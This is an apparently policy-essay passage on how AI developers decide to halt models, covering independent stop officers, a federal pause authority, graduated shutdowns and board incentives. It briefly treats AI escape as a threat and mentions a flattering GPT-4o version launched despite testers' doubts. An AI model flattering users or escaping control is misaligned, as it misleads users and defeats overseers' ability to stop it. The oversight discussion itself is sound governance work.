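Executives who can stop a model often have shares, bonuses and reputations that depend on releasing it. They also tend to trust their own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic held that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, it had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. Both judgements may have been sincere, but outsiders could not check either at the time.

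Developers could give the power to halt a model to someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on its launch, and require any executive who overrules that person to give written reasons. Few developers seem to have such an officer, since the median score in Stelling and colleagues' ratings was zero. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more removed from commercial pressure, but also from the daily evidence. A developer could use both, with an officer who can stop work within minutes and a committee that reviews every decision to overrule the officer or restart work.

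Another remedy is to let an outside authority decide when a pause is warranted. Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested new legislation could give this role to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This would take the decision away from people who profit from the model, and could apply to all American developers at once. A government body would probably be too slow to respond to an escape that lasts three hours, so it could supplement a company's own emergency power but not replace it.

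A developer can reduce the disruption from needless stops by starting with the smallest useful one. Staff could first cut off a model's tools, then pause the run and save a checkpoint, and shut down every copy of the model only if the danger warranted it. After each stop, they should record whether the alarm was real, how long work stopped and what losses resulted. A high share of false stops is a reason to improve the detector or the first check, but it does not by itself justify raising the threshold, since one real attack can do more harm than many interruptions.

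Failing to stop a model when there is good reason to may be more common than stopping one needlessly, and it is harder to see because nobody records a stop that did not happen. An engineer can be blamed for the computing time lost by halting a large run overnight, but can justify waiting by pointing to the uncertainty. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the company launched it anyway. Automatic stops and defaults help because nobody has to take personal responsibility for interrupting a colleague's work.

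The board can change the incentives for decisions that remain with people. It could guarantee that nobody will be penalized for ordering a stop in good faith, and ask each quarter for a list of alerts that reached a trigger but didn't lead to a stop. If there were 40 such alerts and no stops, directors should ask why staff were confident enough to clear every alert.
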